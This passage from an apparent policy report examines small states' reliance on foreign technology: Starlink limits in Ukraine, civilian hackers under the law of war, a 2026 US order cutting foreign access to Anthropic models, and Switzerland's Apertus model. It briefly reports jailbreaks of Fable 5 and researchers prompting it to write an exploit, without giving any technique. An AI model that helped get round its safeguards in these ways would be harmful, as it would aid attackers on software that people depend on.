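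Some help continued, including Starlink, and American officials said they were not withholding information Ukraine needed to defend itself, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian military operations hampered as US cuts critical intelligence sharing*. In practice, defence is hard to separate from attack, because the same picture of a missile launcher can help a city take cover or help an army destroy the launcher.

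Maxar told The Kyiv Independent that the restriction applied only to images shared through American government programmes. Washington was able to impose it because it had been paying for those images. Ukraine could still buy images commercially, but at a high price.

Ukraine got through the week with its own drones, intercepted radio traffic, two satellites of its own and one that Germany provided. France also helped, though its satellites were better at detecting electronic signals. In 2022 a charity had used donations from Ukrainian citizens to buy the army access to a radar satellite from the Finnish company ICEYE. None of the people The Kyiv Independent interviewed thought the pause was an irreversible catastrophe. But it lasted only about a week, so it is weak evidence that Ukraine could have managed for months.

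### Speed limits on satellite links

Starlink service continued through the pause of 2025, but it had always come with conditions. In September 2022 Musk refused to switch on coverage near Crimea for a Ukrainian attack on Russia's fleet. In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had acted to limit the use of Starlink for controlling drones.

In early 2026 SpaceX introduced a speed limit for Starlink terminals to help Ukraine, because Russian units were putting them on drones. Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026) explains that Ukrainian drones kept working because they had access to Starshield, the military version of Starlink. The Pentagon is Starshield's biggest customer, and Musk says the American government controls it. The speed limit stopped Russian drones, but it also seems to have made Ukraine's drones more dependent on Washington.

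On October 14, 2026, Ukrainian drones began to lose their Starshield connection at speeds above about 160 kilometres an hour. The next day the threshold fell to between 60 and 80, and a day later it rose again. Relations with Washington had just deteriorated over Ukrainian strikes on Russian oil refineries, which Trump blamed for high fuel prices before the midterm elections. Two American officials and a Western one told Reuters that the order to limit Starshield had come from inside the White House, according to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026).

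Nobody has accepted responsibility for the slowdown. Musk said that the military and ultimately the president decided on any limits. Trump said he had not made the decision and that Musk should not be blamed, while the secretaries of state and defence denied that the administration was involved, according to ABC News' *Ukraine says Starlink speed limits lifted after a slowdown* (2026). *Starlink Lifts Restrictions on Ukraine, President Zelensky Says* (Hearn, 2026) quotes Musk accusing Ukraine's military of breaking the civilian service's terms by using it "for offensive drone strikes to kill people".

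Ukraine's defence minister announced on October 24 that connections were again stable above 400 kilometres an hour. Al-Monitor's *Zelenskiy says Starshield speed limited again, hampering Ukraine's defences* (2026) reports that the speed limit was back along the entire front line by November 12. SpaceX denied any restrictions and blamed a technical problem. Charter 97's *SpaceX частично сняла ограничения Starlink для Украины* (2026) reports that in late November service was normal in territory Ukraine held but still limited in occupied areas. Zelensky compared asking who was responsible to ping-pong, because each side named the other.

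The speed limits also endangered civilians. Ukraine uses fast interceptor drones to ram Russia's jet-powered attack drones, but the interceptors lost contact with their operators at the speeds they needed. Cook (2026) reports in *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* that Russia was on course to launch up to 6,500 jet-powered drones in November, twelve times as many as in August. Zelensky blamed the limits for successful strikes on electrical substations just before winter.

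Europe had no replacement for Starlink ready. The Straits Times' *Can Europe step in as Ukraine struggles with Starlink* (2026) quotes a satellite consultant who considered OneWeb, the European network closest to Starlink, poorly suited to the front because its terminals are heavy, expensive and use a lot of power. Ukraine would also have to replace thousands of terminals, because Starlink terminals work with no other network. The European Union's planned constellation, IRIS², is years from operation. Bohdan Sas, who co-founded a Ukrainian drone company, concluded that "you can't rely solely on one solution that can be switched off".

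Ukraine had nearly five years, and several warnings, to learn that it could lose access to Starlink. It stayed dependent mainly because nothing else was as good, and an army under attack cannot easily give up its best equipment to prepare for a time when it might lose it.

### When civilians become targets

Mass participation in cyber operations also raises a legal problem. On February 26, 2022, Fedorov invited volunteers to join an "IT Army" and attack Russian targets that organisers listed on the messaging app Telegram. The channel soon had about 300,000 subscribers, though far fewer probably took part. Most participants needed little skill because they ran ready-made software that flooded Russian banks, government portals and other sites with traffic. Stefan Soesanto of ETH Zurich, who studied the IT Army in 2022, concluded that a smaller inner team, probably with links to Ukrainian defence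 and intelligence, carried out more complex operations.

The law of armed conflict divides people into combatants and civilians. Combatants are, broadly, members of a state's armed forces. An enemy may attack them at any time, but it must treat those it captures as prisoners of war and cannot punish them for lawful acts of war. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions protects civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". A civilian who does take a direct part loses that protection while doing so and does not gain a combatant's rights, so the enemy can prosecute them as a criminal.

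In 2009 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published a three-part test for whether an act counts as direct participation in hostilities. The act must be likely to harm the enemy's military operations or capacity, or to cause death, injury or destruction. The harm must follow directly from the act. The act must also be meant to support one side against the other.

Under this test, someone who blocks access to a Russian bank's website for an afternoon is probably not taking a direct part in hostilities, though they may well be committing a crime. A villager who uses eVorog to report the position of a tank column may be taking a direct part if the army uses the report to strike the column. The villager may consider this much less warlike than hacking, but is much closer than the hacker to Russian soldiers who search phones.

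In October 2023 two ICRC advisers, Tilman Rodenhäuser and Mauro Vignati, published eight rules for civilian hackers, drawn from existing law:

1. Do not direct cyberattacks against civilian objects.
2. Do not use malware that spreads by itself and damages military and civilian objects indiscriminately.
3. When attacking a military target, do everything feasible to spare civilians.
4. Do not target medical or humanitarian facilities.
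5. Do not attack what a population needs to survive, or installations such as dams and nuclear plants whose failure could release dangerous forces.
6. Do not threaten violence to spread terror among civilians.
7. Do not incite others to break the law of war.
8. Follow the rules even if the enemy does not.

They also reminded states that they are responsible for hackers who act on their instructions, must not encourage them to break the law, must try to prevent violations and must prosecute war crimes. A spokesman for the IT Army told the BBC that it would do its best to comply. That would be difficult because the group's usual targets included banks. Governments disagree, however, on whether temporarily blocking a website legally counts as an "attack".

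The simplest solution is to enrol volunteers in the armed forces before they act. They then have commanders, training and the rights of combatants, but they also become lawful targets. In October 2025 Ukraine's parliament gave initial approval to a bill to create a military cyber force with a reserve. A small state could arrange enrolment in peacetime and limit unenrolled volunteers to repairing civilian systems, work that does not make them lawful targets.

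### Company staff and servers

A foreign company's employees are civilians too. Engineers who keep a ministry's pension system running or remove criminal hackers from its email take no direct part in hostilities, but those who help steer a particular strike or break into an enemy command system probably do. Lawyers disagree about work in between, such as defending a military network during a battle.

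Under a separate test for equipment, an object becomes a lawful target if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. A Starlink terminal on an attack drone clearly qualifies. A data centre that stores both school records and Delta's maps could also qualify, although the attacker would have to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. In 2023 an advisory board to the ICRC recommended separating military from civilian data and networks as far as feasible. Separation is sensible but expensive, since cloud computing is cheap largely because many customers share the same machines.

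Location has protected Ukraine's evacuated data more than the law has. The data is stored in countries that mostly belong to NATO, where a Russian missile strike on a data centre could start a war with the whole alliance. A small state that stored its data in a neighbouring country involved in the same war would gain much less protection. Satellites also lack the protection of NATO territory, and in October 2022 a Russian diplomat told a United Nations committee that "quasi-civilian" satellites could become legitimate targets for retaliation.

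### What a small state could count on

American companies chose to help Ukraine, and in 2022 they had strong reasons to do so. Western opinion was overwhelmingly on Ukraine's side, Washington encouraged them, and most were already leaving Russia, which was a fairly small market. A company with factories or large sales in China would find it harder to help Taiwan so openly. A state that suffered months of deniable cyberattacks but no invasion might never attract the same sympathy.

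Other small states might not get the same funding either. In the first years of the war, Ukraine relied on free services and on subscriptions paid for by allies. Poland and the United States had strategic reasons to pay for Ukraine that they may not have for a distant small state. Finland's contracts with its suppliers create obligations in peacetime, which is safer than asking companies for help on the day of an invasion. But a contract with SpaceX would not have stopped the American government from restricting a service it controls.

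Geography also helped Ukraine. Amazon could bring storage devices overland from Poland, and the country was large enough for its capital to hold out while technicians copied the data. Singapore and Taiwan are islands that an enemy could blockade, and Estonia might not have even a weekend to copy its data. All three would have to move their data beforehand. They would also need a list of their most important applications and legal permission to run them abroad. Both preparations cost very little, but Ukraine had to improvise them.

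Foreign help is most dependable when it gives the recipient something it can keep. Ukraine kept the copies of its registers, its trained staff and the battlefield video its own crews had recorded, whatever happened in Washington. Satellite connections and daily images were available only as long as the providers kept supplying them, and the same is true of a frontier model that a company runs on its own servers. A small state can use such services, but it needs to plan and practise working without each of them. It should also expect less bargaining power than Ukraine, because a country at peace has no battlefield data to trade.

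## The June 2026 suspension of foreign access to Anthropic's models

In March 2025 Washington paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine to pressure Kyiv. In June 2026 it barred foreigners everywhere from two of Anthropic's AI models, although it had no dispute with most of the countries affected. The order lasted 18 days and seems to have done little damage, but it is the best test so far of whether a state on good terms with the United States can rely on American AI for its defence.

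### Restricted access before the order

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public, because attackers could have used its skill at finding software flaws. Under Project Glasswing, it gave access to organisations that maintain important software, so they could repair flaws before anyone else found them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven launch partners, all American, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use.

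By June 2, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. That day, Anthropic said it would add about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Many of these organisations work in power, water, healthcare or communications, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* quotes a Financial Times list of 14 of the countries, which includes Sweden, Switzerland and Australia but not Finland, Estonia, Singapore or Taiwan. The list was incomplete, so a missing country may still have had a partner. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, so makers of software used only in Estonia or Singapore were unlikely to qualify.

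The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was about to become the first EU body with access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Then, on June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

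### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic received a directive from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday, June 12. The directive required it to suspend access to both new models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The New Statesman (2026) reported that the company had 90 minutes to respond. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that evening, including Americans, and left its other models running.

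Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order on testing advanced models for security risks for up to a month before release. Participation was voluntary, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Within two weeks, then, the government had moved from inviting AI companies to cooperate to taking a product off the market.

On June 26 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, partly relaxed the order. A second letter let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic described the partners as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Tech Policy Press reported that the exemption also covered their foreign employees. A Canadian engineer at a listed American utility could therefore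 use the model, but the Canadian government's cyber defenders could not.

The same day, OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said it limited the release at the government's request, called this a short-term step and expected a wider release within weeks. Winter-Levy (2026) writes in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* that the administration appeared to "strong-arm" the company. The government later lifted this restriction too.

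On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both Anthropic models. According to Bove (2026), he explained that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, but Mythos 5 came back more slowly. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that a set of American organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 and the company was still working with the government to extend access to other Glasswing partners at home and abroad.

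The outcome was tiered access, in which different groups of users got models of different strength. Selected American organisations had Mythos 5, foreign partners were waiting for it, and the public had Fable 5 with its safeguards. The American government had a say in who belonged to the top tier.

At least some of the early partners kept the older Mythos Preview throughout. The directive did not mention that model, so partners were unsure whether they could keep using it. Jon Lavender, the chief technology officer of the industrial security company Dragos, confirmed that his company still had it, and so did Cisco, according to National Technology News' *Anthropic leaves select firms with Mythos access*. Several others told Bloomberg the same, but ENISA lost its access, according to heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos*. Dragos and Cisco are both American, and it remains unclear whether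 any foreign partner kept Mythos Preview.

### How a rule about foreigners shut out everyone

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice telling one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains the two powers the letter cited. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other applies when an export might help the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown knew of no earlier case in which the department had used these powers against every foreign person.

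The letter covered foreigners inside the United States because of a rule on "deemed exports". If a company in California gives controlled technology to a Swedish employee, American law can treat this as an export to Sweden, even though the technology has not left the country.

Anthropic could not apply such a rule selectively because it had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. A payment card or an internet address may suggest where someone lives, but neither proves citizenship. Many people also use a model indirectly, through a company's coding tool or an automated agent, so one corporate account can serve staff of many nationalities. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that indirect use can also count as a deemed export. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s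 top models*, calls a global shutdown "the path of least resistance" on a cloud service that all customers share.

The legal basis was doubtful. Fable 5's users send questions and receive answers but never see the model's parameters or code. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill that would let the department control such use. The government could reply that a rival might put huge numbers of questions to a model and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay finds this unconvincing. Engineers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, with difficulty, yet the rules do not treat giving a foreigner the program as a deemed export.

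An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23. The government withdrew the order a week later, so the courts may never decide whether it was lawful, and a future administration could issue a similar one. A weak legal basis gives allies little protection, because a lawsuit takes months and foreign users lost access to the models in one evening.

### The disputed security risk

The letter did not say what the danger was. Anthropic understood from officials that they had learned of a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Someone had posted a jailbreak for Fable 5 on X on June 10, but Anthropic traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

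Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export control bureau, told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the model's risks, according to S&P Global. He declined to confirm or deny a report that Amazon CEO Andy Jassy had raised concerns with the White House. When asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department.

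Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. It then gave other models the tasks from Amazon's report. Many weaker models found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same exploit, including Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If these results are right, everything the order took away from foreign attackers was easily available elsewhere.

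Anthropic, which wanted its product back on sale, is the source both for these tests and for the claim that CAISI's researchers considered the safeguards extraordinarily strong. In the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British parliament, one member said that AISI had found ways round the safeguards before the launch and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. Anthropic had never described the safeguards as perfect. It said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities, but that somebody probably would eventually.

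Even if the risk was serious, barring foreigners was an odd remedy, because an American criminal could use the same jailbreak. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, offers the most plausible explanation. It suggests that officials wanted to stop an unsafe release, used export control because they had no other legal tool at hand, and did not intend to cut off Europe. Consistent with this, the government lifted the order after Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also flags more harmless requests.

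Others suspected that the government held a grudge against Anthropic. Kahn (2026) recounts in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the company had refused to allow the Pentagon all lawful uses of its models, because it wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Trump told federal agencies in February to stop using the models, and the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk" in March. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, instead blamed Anthropic's publicity, saying a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it.

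None of these explanations involves anything Sweden or Japan had done, so better relations with Washington would probably not have spared them. The order differs in this way from the pause in Ukraine, which Kyiv could hope to end by making concessions.

### What allies lost

The order did less harm than people abroad feared. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few organisations could have come to depend on it. Its classifiers also blocked requests to search for software flaws, even from possible defenders, which limited its use for the most important security work. Users could go back to Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's main public model until that week.

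The foreign institutions that had just joined Glasswing lost more. Partners use Mythos models to find flaws, write fixes, check new software before release and simulate attacks on their own networks. ENISA could do none of this with Mythos during the order. The 150 organisations Anthropic had announced on June 2 first had to meet its security requirements, so many had probably not begun work when the order came ten days later and delayed their start. Nobody knows how many flaws went unfixed for longer because of the order.

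The law firm CMS cites a Reuters report that American restrictions kept Mythos from many major British banks, while a select group that included American institutions had access. The excluded British banks could not use the model to check the software they write themselves.

### How allied governments responded

European politicians had long worried that Washington could cut off their access to American technology. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, writes that the US government had effectively used this "kill switch" for the first time. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, replied that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026). Euronews reported that a Commission spokesperson said such models were valuable for cyber defence but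 also raised serious security concerns.

The Commission then opened talks with the White House. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) points out that the EU now had to negotiate with the government that could switch the model off rather than the company that made it. Anthropic had offered the EU access only days before the order, after weeks of discussion.

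British Prime Minister Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend after the order lobbying Washington for an exemption, but a source close to Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web. American officials indicated that they were more likely to relax the rule for everyone, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*, and they did so at the end of June.

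Britain had better information than most allies. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the Lords on June 16 that AISI had tested both models before their release and that the government had then used the findings to advise companies on their defences. Britain therefore got some benefit from the models even while it could not use them. Asked how the country would avoid such dependence, the minister spoke of building technologies that other countries cannot do without and mentioned a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware.

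Within a week, more than 100 senior American and allied cyber experts also objected, signing an open letter that asked Washington to lift the restrictions, according to *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* by the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank. Some called the order an own goal that weakened the allies' common defence. The think tank adds that trust between European and American cyber specialists survived because they had worked together for years. Such ties can help specialists pass on warnings, but they could not restore access to Mythos.

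### How much an alliance is worth

Supporters of relying on allies can point out that Anthropic had extended Glasswing mostly to countries friendly to the United States, that Washington reversed the order in less than three weeks, and that American users had lost the models too. An ally that had spent billions on its own model because of the order might now regret it.

On June 13, nobody outside the American government knew whether the order would last 18 days or two years, so a hospital or power company had to decide whether to rebuild its tools around another model without knowing if the work would be needed. Allies got no priority when Washington began to relax the order. The first exemptions went to American organisations, and even the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance had none.

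Frequent policy changes are themselves a problem. Brookings, an American think tank, lists the order alongside a 2025 licence requirement for selling Nvidia's H20 chips to China, which Washington also reversed. A state can prepare for a permanent ban by building or buying a substitute, but that expense is much harder to justify when access may soon return and then be withdrawn again.

Companies can still make inexpensive preparations. Greenberg Traurig advised its clients to list every tool that calls an AI model, check what happens when the model is unavailable, and find out whether the tool switches automatically to the newest version. Finland's contracts with suppliers could require these steps as a form of civil preparedness for software. A second supplier would help if one company failed. But the American government restricted OpenAI's newest model two weeks after it restricted Anthropic's,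 so a second American supplier offers little protection against such restrictions.

The terms of Fable 5's return tied Anthropic more closely to Washington. The company promised American officials expanded early access to important new models, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and advance copies of its reports on attackers. Some of this continued earlier work. Anthropic made no such promises to allies in the same announcement, and Singapore got much weaker ones in October.

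### Bargaining together

The British think tank Chatham House argues that middle powers should cooperate instead of each seeking its own arrangement. Its *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), published nine days before the order, drew on earlier cyber crises to argue that middle powers are "stronger working together than apart". After the reversal, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) urged them to use that month's United Nations talks on AI as a basis for working together, such as by building AI with limited resources and preparing for a shared crisis. In October, *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) called on Britain to help bring about such cooperation.

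The events of June support this argument only in part. Britain and the EU negotiated separately, and neither won an exemption. But the EU, which bargains for 27 countries and has a huge market, could not get ENISA's access back before the general reversal. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Failure of Middle Power Concerts* describes another discouraging case, in which Japan and South Korea had good reasons to face the United States together in their trade disputes but kept settling separately. Countries face the same temptation with AI, because one that gets a private exemption has less reason to fight for everyone else's.

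A coalition also needs to control something that the United States would not want to lose. The German Marshall Fund notes that Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea control important parts of the chip industry, including the advanced lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon. It doubts that controls on frontier AI could work without these countries. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, recommends small groups of countries with complementary strengths. Winter-Levy sets out four scenarios for middle powers and thinks that control over a bottleneck in AI supply would be valuable in almost all of them.

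This kind of leverage works slowly. If the Netherlands stopped exporting lithography machines, existing data centres would keep running, and American AI companies might not feel the shortage for a year or more. Threatening to stop exports could hardly have reversed an 18-day order, but it could help allies get guarantees beforehand, such as a minimum notice period or a standing exemption for their cyber agencies. The German Marshall Fund proposes a transatlantic working group to settle disputes over AI export controls before they cause friction. That group would have to include the United States, whereas Chatham House wants middle powers to cooperate more with one another.

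Small states would gain the most from a coalition but usually have the least to offer it. Estonia has no essential chip machinery. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips but could not easily threaten to withhold them, because it relies on American weapons. In June the G7 discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced AI. Chatham House expects this to increase fears of a cybersecurity gap between countries with access and those without. Finland and Singapore are not G7 members, so other governments would decide whether they get access.

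### Restricted findings about encryption

In December 2026 a dispute arose over access to knowledge of weaknesses in encryption, which protects bank transfers, logins and software updates. *Quantum poses the next big cybersecurity threat. Urgent preparation is needed* (Wade, 2026) describes growing concern about the security of widely used encryption systems. The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The agency wanted a small team to do any further work in coordination with it. The companies had already told the government about weaknesses they had found.

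The companies did not announce a pause. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on December 5, said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing a weakness before anyone can repair it helps attackers first. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, accepts the need for careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. She argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. If she is right, states that have not heard about a weakness may face attackers who have found it themselves.

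A small state will find it harder to plan for a security flaw that others keep secret than for the loss of a model. Fable 5's users noticed immediately when it disappeared and could switch to something else, but a government that has not been told about a flaw in its encryption has no reason to switch. Estonia had time to repair its ID cards in 2017 because independent researchers warned it two months before they published. If a model at an American company finds the next such flaw, whether Estonia is warned may depend on that company and the NSA.

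The NSA has reasons both to give such warnings and to withhold them. It protects American government systems but also breaks into foreign ones, and a flaw is more useful for breaking in while it remains secret. Chatham House mentions reports that Anthropic engineers help the agency use Mythos in operations against adversaries. Close allies may still get a warning, since the United States also suffers if their banks or armed forces are exposed, but they cannot check whether the NSA has told them everything.

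States can prepare in some ways without knowing the findings. They can record which kind of encryption each important system uses, and design systems so that engineers can quickly switch to another, as Estonia's ID-card chips allowed in 2017. Singapore set its 2031 target for quantum-resistant encryption before the December reports, so it may need to reconsider the date.

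## Switzerland's Apertus and the limits of sovereign AI

A state that cannot count on access to American models could try to have its own. Governments call this sovereign AI, meaning AI that a state can run and control without permission from another state or a foreign company. They differ on whether the term covers the model, the computers, the data or all three. Switzerland has gone further than most countries of its size. In September 2025, ETH Zurich and EPFL in Lausanne, both federal universities, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) released a language model called Apertus. The US government cannot switch Apertus off, but the model is much weaker than those that worry cyber defenders.

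### What the Swiss built

Apertus comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues trained it on 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, from 1,811 languages (*Apertus*, 2025). About 40 percent of the text is in languages other than English, including Romansh, the least spoken of Switzerland's four national languages.

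Apertus is Latin for "open". The Swiss team released the model's parameters, code, data recipes and intermediate versions, while most developers of open-weight models publish the parameters and say little about the training data. Public authorities can therefore check what Apertus learned from. The team also designed the model to comply with European law. It left out websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025, even where it had older copies of their pages, and used a training method that keeps the model from memorising text word for word.

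These rules put Apertus at some performance disadvantage, because commercial developers often also train on licensed or undisclosed material. The team accepts this, and Imanol Schlag, one of its leaders, told CSCS (2026) that "Apertus is not about competing with frontier models". He wants organisations to have a trustworthy model they can build on.

Most of the funding was public. EPFL AI Center's *Apertus* puts the investment at over 10 million GPU hours (GPUs are the chips that do most AI computing), plus funds from the universities' governing board. At an assumed rental price of $2 to $3 an hour, the computing would be worth $20 million to $30 million. The main training run of the larger model used about 6 million of those hours, on up to 4,096 GPUs at once, and roughly 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity.

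### Test results and actual use

At its release, Apertus was among the best fully open models but well behind open-weight ones. The fairest comparison is with Qwen2.5-72B, a model of similar size that the Chinese company Alibaba had published a year earlier. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that Apertus scored 69.6 percent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 86.6 for Qwen. In coding and mathematics, Apertus averaged 54.4 against 74.6, and even a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters averaged 68.8. The Swiss team had not yet used the reinforcement learning that improves these skills in most other models.

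Apertus did best in languages. Before the final stage of training, it beat every model in the comparison on XCOPA, a multilingual test of common sense. But a national model does not automatically know more about its own country than a foreign one does. At the same stage, Apertus scored 60.2 percent on its team's own test of knowledge about Switzerland, against 72.7 percent for Qwen.

Apertus 1.5, released in July 2026, can also handle images and audio. Liip, a Zurich digital agency, uses it in a chatbot that answers questions about the city. Liip's *Apertus 1.5 first impressions from using Switzerland’s updated AI model* compares it with GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's smallest GPT-5.6 model. On 25 questions that users had asked one system or the other, automated scoring rated 76 percent of Apertus's answers good and 92 percent of Luna's. Apertus also cost about four times as much per token. Some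 of its mistakes occurred because the surrounding software fetched outdated documents.

By September 2026, people had downloaded Apertus more than four million times and the project knew of at least 70 deployments, according to *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026). The canton of Ticino uses it to translate administrative documents, including those of its migration office, without sending them to a commercial provider. A Basel newsroom uses it to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts. Also in September, the Swiss company Proton added Apertus to its AI assistant, which will give the Apertus researchers their first direct feedback from everyday use, according to *Apertus partners with Proton’s Lumo AI assistant* (Anchisi, 2026).

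None of these uses is cyber defence. Artificialy, a Ticino company that works extensively with Apertus, told Ibrahim that the model still trails other open-weight models at carrying out multi-step tasks on its own. Searching a network for intruders or a program for flaws is that kind of task.

### Singapore and South Korea

AI Singapore, a government-funded programme, trained its first SEA-LION models from scratch, then switched to adapting foreign models to Southeast Asian languages. One recent version builds on Apertus. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Ibrahim that the programme chose Apertus because researchers need to know exactly what data a model learned from. Adapting a model costs far less than training one, but each new version depends on someone else publishing a good model to start from.

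South Korea has spent more than either. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams to build national models, with a budget of roughly 530 billion won (close to $400 million) and a target of 95 percent of the performance of leading foreign models. In January 2026 it dropped the internet company Naver, whose model contained a component that Alibaba had trained. Nvidia, the American chip designer, has agreed to supply South Korea's government and companies with more than 260,000 GPUs, about 24 times as many as in Alps, the supercomputer on which the Swiss trained Apertus. This spending can bring South Korea much closer to the frontier than Switzerland can get, but South Korea still buys its chips from an American company.

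### The arithmetic of the gap

Training takes about six arithmetic operations for each parameter and each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. For the larger Apertus model this gives

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues made a more detailed estimate of 6.74 × 10²⁴. The rule of thumb gives a figure 7 percent lower because it leaves out some of the computation, such as comparing tokens with one another.

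As of July 2026, the largest known training run was for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to the research group Epoch AI. That is 74 times as many as Apertus used. The Swiss team thinks it could repeat its own run in about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs. At that speed, matching Grok 4 would take seven years on all 10,752 GPUs in Alps, even with no other users.

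The gap is probably wider now. Grok 4 came out two months before Apertus, and the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Companies publish little about their latest training runs, so outsiders can't say how large they are. Epoch AI projected that by the start of 2027 about 30 models would have been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, 15 times as many as Apertus.

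The final training run is also a small part of the cost of developing a model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that about a tenth of it went to the runs that produced its released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, including serving its customers, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At that rate, it spends the equivalent of the entire Swiss allotment in four to seven hours.

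More computing does not guarantee a better model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model, yet testers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals. Epoch AI adds that a competitor who learns which methods worked could repeat the results for a fraction of the original cost. The Chinese company Moonshot seems to have done something like this. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* describes it as competing with Anthropic and OpenAI with "far, far fewer resources". But Moonshot's Kimi K3 model has 2.8 trillion parameters, 40 times as many as Apertus, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Even following the frontier costs far more than Switzerland has spent.

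### What a small state can hold

Sovereignty over AI has several layers, and Switzerland controls some much more firmly than others.

| Layer | In the case of Apertus | Can a small state hold it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia designs them in the United States; a Taiwanese company makes them | Only the ones it has already bought |
| Data centre | CSCS runs Alps in Lugano on hydropower | Yes |
| Model | Anyone may copy and change it | Yes, and the same is true of foreign open-weight models |
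| Data | Public web text, with published recipes | Yes, though much less than commercial developers have |
| Staff | Researchers and engineers at public institutions | Partly, because companies can hire them away |

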